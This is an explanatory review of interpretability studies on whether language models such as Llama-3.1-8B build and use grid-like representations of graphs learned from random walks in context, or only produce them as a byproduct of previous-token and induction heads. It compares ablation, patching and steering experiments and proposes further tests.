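According to Arditi, the grid can appear even if the model doesn't need it, because previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. In a random walk on the grid, the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's hidden state therefore contains information about the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours.

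He tested the idea on 16 random vectors with 4,096 entries each, one for every place on the grid. Each vector eᵢ gets the average of its neighbours' vectors added to it:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

Before this step, a principal component analysis shows a shapeless cloud. After a single step, it shows a four-by-four grid.

The three-word example shows why. Long random vectors are almost at right angles, like the early vectors in the table. Apple has one neighbour, bird, so it becomes (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0). Bird has two neighbours, so it becomes (0, 1, 0) + ½(1, 0, 0) + ½(0, 0, 1) = (½, 1, ½). Milk becomes (0, 1, 1). These are the late vectors from the table, with bird halfway between the other two. The words form a line in the right order, although no part of the calculation represents the line as a whole.

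The model's individual hidden states fit this account. Arditi plotted the last 200 positions separately and found that when "math" followed "plane", its states tended to lie between the averages for the two words. The same was true when "math" followed "egg". A plot of the 16 averages hides this pattern because it merges all occurrences of each word.

Arditi acknowledges several limits of the toy model. It adds the previous word's vector unchanged, but a real head's value matrix and output projection transform the vector and pass on only part of it. The toy model also has a single step, whereas Llama has many heads and MLP layers that process the result further.

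The timing is harder to explain, because previous-token heads work from the start of a text but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Averaging over more occurrences can't explain the delay, since Park and colleagues' window covers the latest 50 tokens however long the text is. Arditi points to *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), which presents a theory that hidden states converge both over the context and from layer to layer, favouring states that vary smoothly across the graph. This theory may explain the delay, but it involves much more than one round of mixing.

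### Removing the grid instead of the heads

A more direct test removes the grid and leaves the heads unchanged. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, kept the same 16 words in the same places, so the grid lay along similar directions in every walk. He found three directions that captured most of the grid and removed them from the hidden states.

| Removed | Accuracy |
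|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| Three grid directions | 69.5% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Those heads and the grid directions | 20% |

Ransome concludes that previous-token heads help the model partly through the grid, which would make the grid more than a byproduct. Ransome also concludes that something besides these heads contributes to the grid.

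But removing random directions is too weak a control. The averages for 16 words can differ from one another along at most 15 directions. Removing three random directions out of 4,096 barely changes these differences, while removing the three grid directions takes away up to a fifth of the directions that distinguish the words. An induction head must match the current word to its earlier occurrences, so making the words harder to tell apart would harm copying too. A better control would remove three random directions chosen from those 15.

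The same problem affects an intervention by Park and colleagues. They changed the last word's hidden state so that its position along the first principal components matched that of another word on the grid, and counted a success if the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of this other word. This happened in 57 per cent of cases with two components and 68 per cent with three, compared with 16 per cent for a random vector, so the components clearly influence the prediction. However, in Arditi's toy model these components are combinations of the word vectors, so moving "apple" to the place of "sun" also makes its hidden state more like that of "sun". An induction head might then copy whatever followed "sun". Park and colleagues describe the causal evidence as incomplete.

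### Using the grid later in the prompt

If a model has learned a map, it should be able to use it for more than predicting the next step. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The graphs were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, and the models' hidden states came to reflect them, as Llama's had.

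They first varied where the walk appeared in the prompt. In the *prefilled* condition, the walk started the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the *instruction* condition, the walk was in the user's message along with a request to predict the next word, and several formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The models reliably named a neighbour in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition. Their hidden states reflected the graph about equally well in both.

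Copying would explain this gap. An induction head matches the current token to its earlier occurrences, and in the instruction condition that token is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk. But the gap is also consistent with a model that reads positions from the grid, because such a model would also have to retrieve the last word first.

In the rule task, the prompt gives the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word lies two places below the first. The model must apply the rule to a new word. Copying pairs from the walk doesn't help, because the two words never appear next to each other there. The models did poorly on most graphs and reached about 40 per cent on the four-by-four grid.

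Even this result may have little to do with the grid. On a four-by-four grid, only eight words have another word two places below them. The prompt shows six of these pairs, which contain 12 of the 16 words, and the question contains a thirteenth. A model that picks one of the three remaining words at random would be right a third of the time. For the rule "one place below", Lepori and colleagues calculate that guessing among the neighbours seen in the walk also gives about 33 per cent accuracy.

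A control experiment replaced the walk with an explicit list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid. The models could therefore learn the rule from examples, and their difficulty was in using what they had learned from the walk. The same words' hidden states also reflected the grid less clearly in the examples than in the walk.

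Reasoning models from 2025 had similar trouble. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the open-weight models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given explicit coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost always right.

Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely *inert*, meaning that a researcher can read them but they play no causal role in the response. They infer this from the models' failures and did not remove the grid to see whether the answers changed. Their claim is about tasks that come after the walk, so it doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' claim about predicting the walk.

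### Demonstrations that make the grid useful

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found that the result of the rule task depends on the prompt. Before the actual task, they placed up to 32 demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples of the rule and a correct answer. The demonstrations used the same kind of graph but assigned the words to different places, so the model couldn't copy the answer from them. Accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models they examined most closely and on all five graphs. Lepori and colleagues had seen no benefit from three similar demonstrations, but theirs kept every word in the same place.

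The demonstrations changed the direction in which the grid lay. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. But the demonstrations did not make the grid clearer. Linear probes identified neighbouring words about equally well with and without them, and the normalised Dirichlet energy of the walk hardly changed.

Matsutani and colleagues then removed the grid directions from the hidden states of the walk and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They compared this drop with the drop from removing the same number of random directions, scaled so that both removals changed each hidden state by the same amount. Removing the grid directions caused a larger extra drop, relative to removing random ones, when the prompt contained demonstrations.

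The attention weights fit this result. The researchers measured how much attention the last token paid to the walk and how much it paid to the examples of the rule. As demonstrations were added, the walk's share of this combined attention rose in the middle and later layers. The same rise appeared when they multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector. Both passages are in every prompt, so dilution by the added text can't explain the shift.

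This is better evidence that a model can use the grid than the plain-walk experiments, because copying neighbours doesn't solve the rule task. But Matsutani and colleagues note that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as ruling out words that have already appeared. They also caution that their control doesn't cover other information relevant to the task. If the grid directions help identify the words, removing those directions could harm the answer for that reason.

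### Two graphs in one text

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that Llama-3.1-8B represents a graph as a whole. Their texts switched, in stretches of 100 tokens, between walks on a four-by-four grid and walks on a ring of 16 words. In one version, both graphs used the same words. When each graph supplied half the text, the averaged hidden states at layer 26 showed both graphs, in two sets of directions at right angles to each other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying local steps would produce a single blend.

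A blend can look just like this, however. Suppose four words belong to two graphs. In graph 1, the neighbours are apple–bird and milk–sand, and in graph 2 they are apple–milk and bird–sand. If the text uses both equally, Arditi's rule adds half of each neighbour to each word:

| | apple | bird | milk | sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed vector | (1, ½, ½, 0) | (½, 1, 0, ½) | (½, 0, 1, ½) | (0, ½, ½, 1) |
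| Position along ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Position along ½(1, −1, 1, −1) | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |

These two directions contain all the variation among the four vectors. Neighbours in graph 1 coincide along one direction, and neighbours in graph 2 coincide along the other, so plain averaging has put the two graphs in separate directions. Principal components are always at right angles, so finding the graphs at right angles isn't extra evidence. A real grid and ring won't separate as neatly as in this example, but both can appear without the model inferring either.

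Their energy measurements don't support the claim either. Lower values should mean a closer match to the graph, but in their texts the normalised energy rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the model needed more context to learn the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a preference for simpler graphs, which they say copying can't explain. But the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so a model that copies pairs would also need a longer text to include them all.

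Next, they patched the last token's hidden state from a walk on one graph into a walk on the other graph that ended on the same word. A recovery of 1 means the model's preference for one graph's neighbours transferred completely. They also looked separately at neighbours whose connection never appeared in the receiving text. In the last column, a positive number means the model favoured these neighbours over those from the receiving text's graph.

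| Patched layer | Recovery | Preference for neighbours unseen in the receiving text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

The high recovery in layer 30 is unsurprising because only one layer follows it (Kowalyshyn and colleagues number the 32 layers from 0). The unseen connections had appeared dozens of times in the text that supplied the hidden state, so the model could have copied the neighbours there, before the patch. Connections that the model had never encountered would be stronger evidence.

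The steering experiment has better controls. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average last-token hidden state in ring texts from the average in grid texts, and added the difference to new ring texts. At five times its natural size, this vector produced 45 per cent of the full shift towards the grid's neighbours. A random vector of equal length produced 2 per cent, and a vector calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The hidden state therefore contains a general signal of which graph the text follows, and this signal can influence the prediction. At its natural size, though, the vector produced only 9 per cent of the shift, and it had much less effect on connections that the text had not shown.

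Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model copies steps and infers the graph at the same time. That may be true, but only their steering results clearly point to anything beyond copying, and the signal behind those results could be much simpler than a map.

### What would separate the accounts

The researchers agree that the grid appears, and Arditi's experiments are strong evidence that induction circuits produce most of the correct predictions on a plain walk. The disagreement is about whether the grid also contributes to those predictions, as Park and colleagues claim, or is only a byproduct. Lepori and colleagues' negative results are compatible with Matsutani and colleagues' positive ones, because a model may need demonstrations before it uses the grid in a new task. Both teams also used different models from the Llama model at the centre of the dispute.

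Path patching could test the byproduct claim directly. The output of previous-token heads reaches the induction heads and everything else in later layers. A researcher could keep that output where the induction heads compute their keys and remove it everywhere else. If the grid then disappears from the late layers and accuracy stays near 90 per cent, the model doesn't need the grid to predict the walk. If accuracy falls, the model's predictions must also depend on that output in some other way, plausibly through the grid.

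A second experiment would test whether the model can predict a step that has never appeared in the text. Leaving one connection out of a long walk won't work, because its absence would be evidence that the connection doesn't exist. Hosseini and colleagues' more complex grid avoids this problem. Each of its 16 places has four words, and the walk shows one of them at random on each visit, so the text can connect two places many times without ever showing a particular pair of their words together. But the four words were similar in meaning, for example all animals, so a head that matches similar words could copy from one to another.

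If each place held four unrelated words, the model could learn which words belong together only from the walk. A model that copies exact pairs would not favour a withheld pair. If the model predicted the pair anyway, the grid might still have come from previous-token heads. These heads mix in each word's neighbours, which makes words with the same neighbours more alike, and an induction head could match words by that similarity. In that case, Arditi would be right about where the grid comes from, and Park and colleagues would be right that the model uses it.
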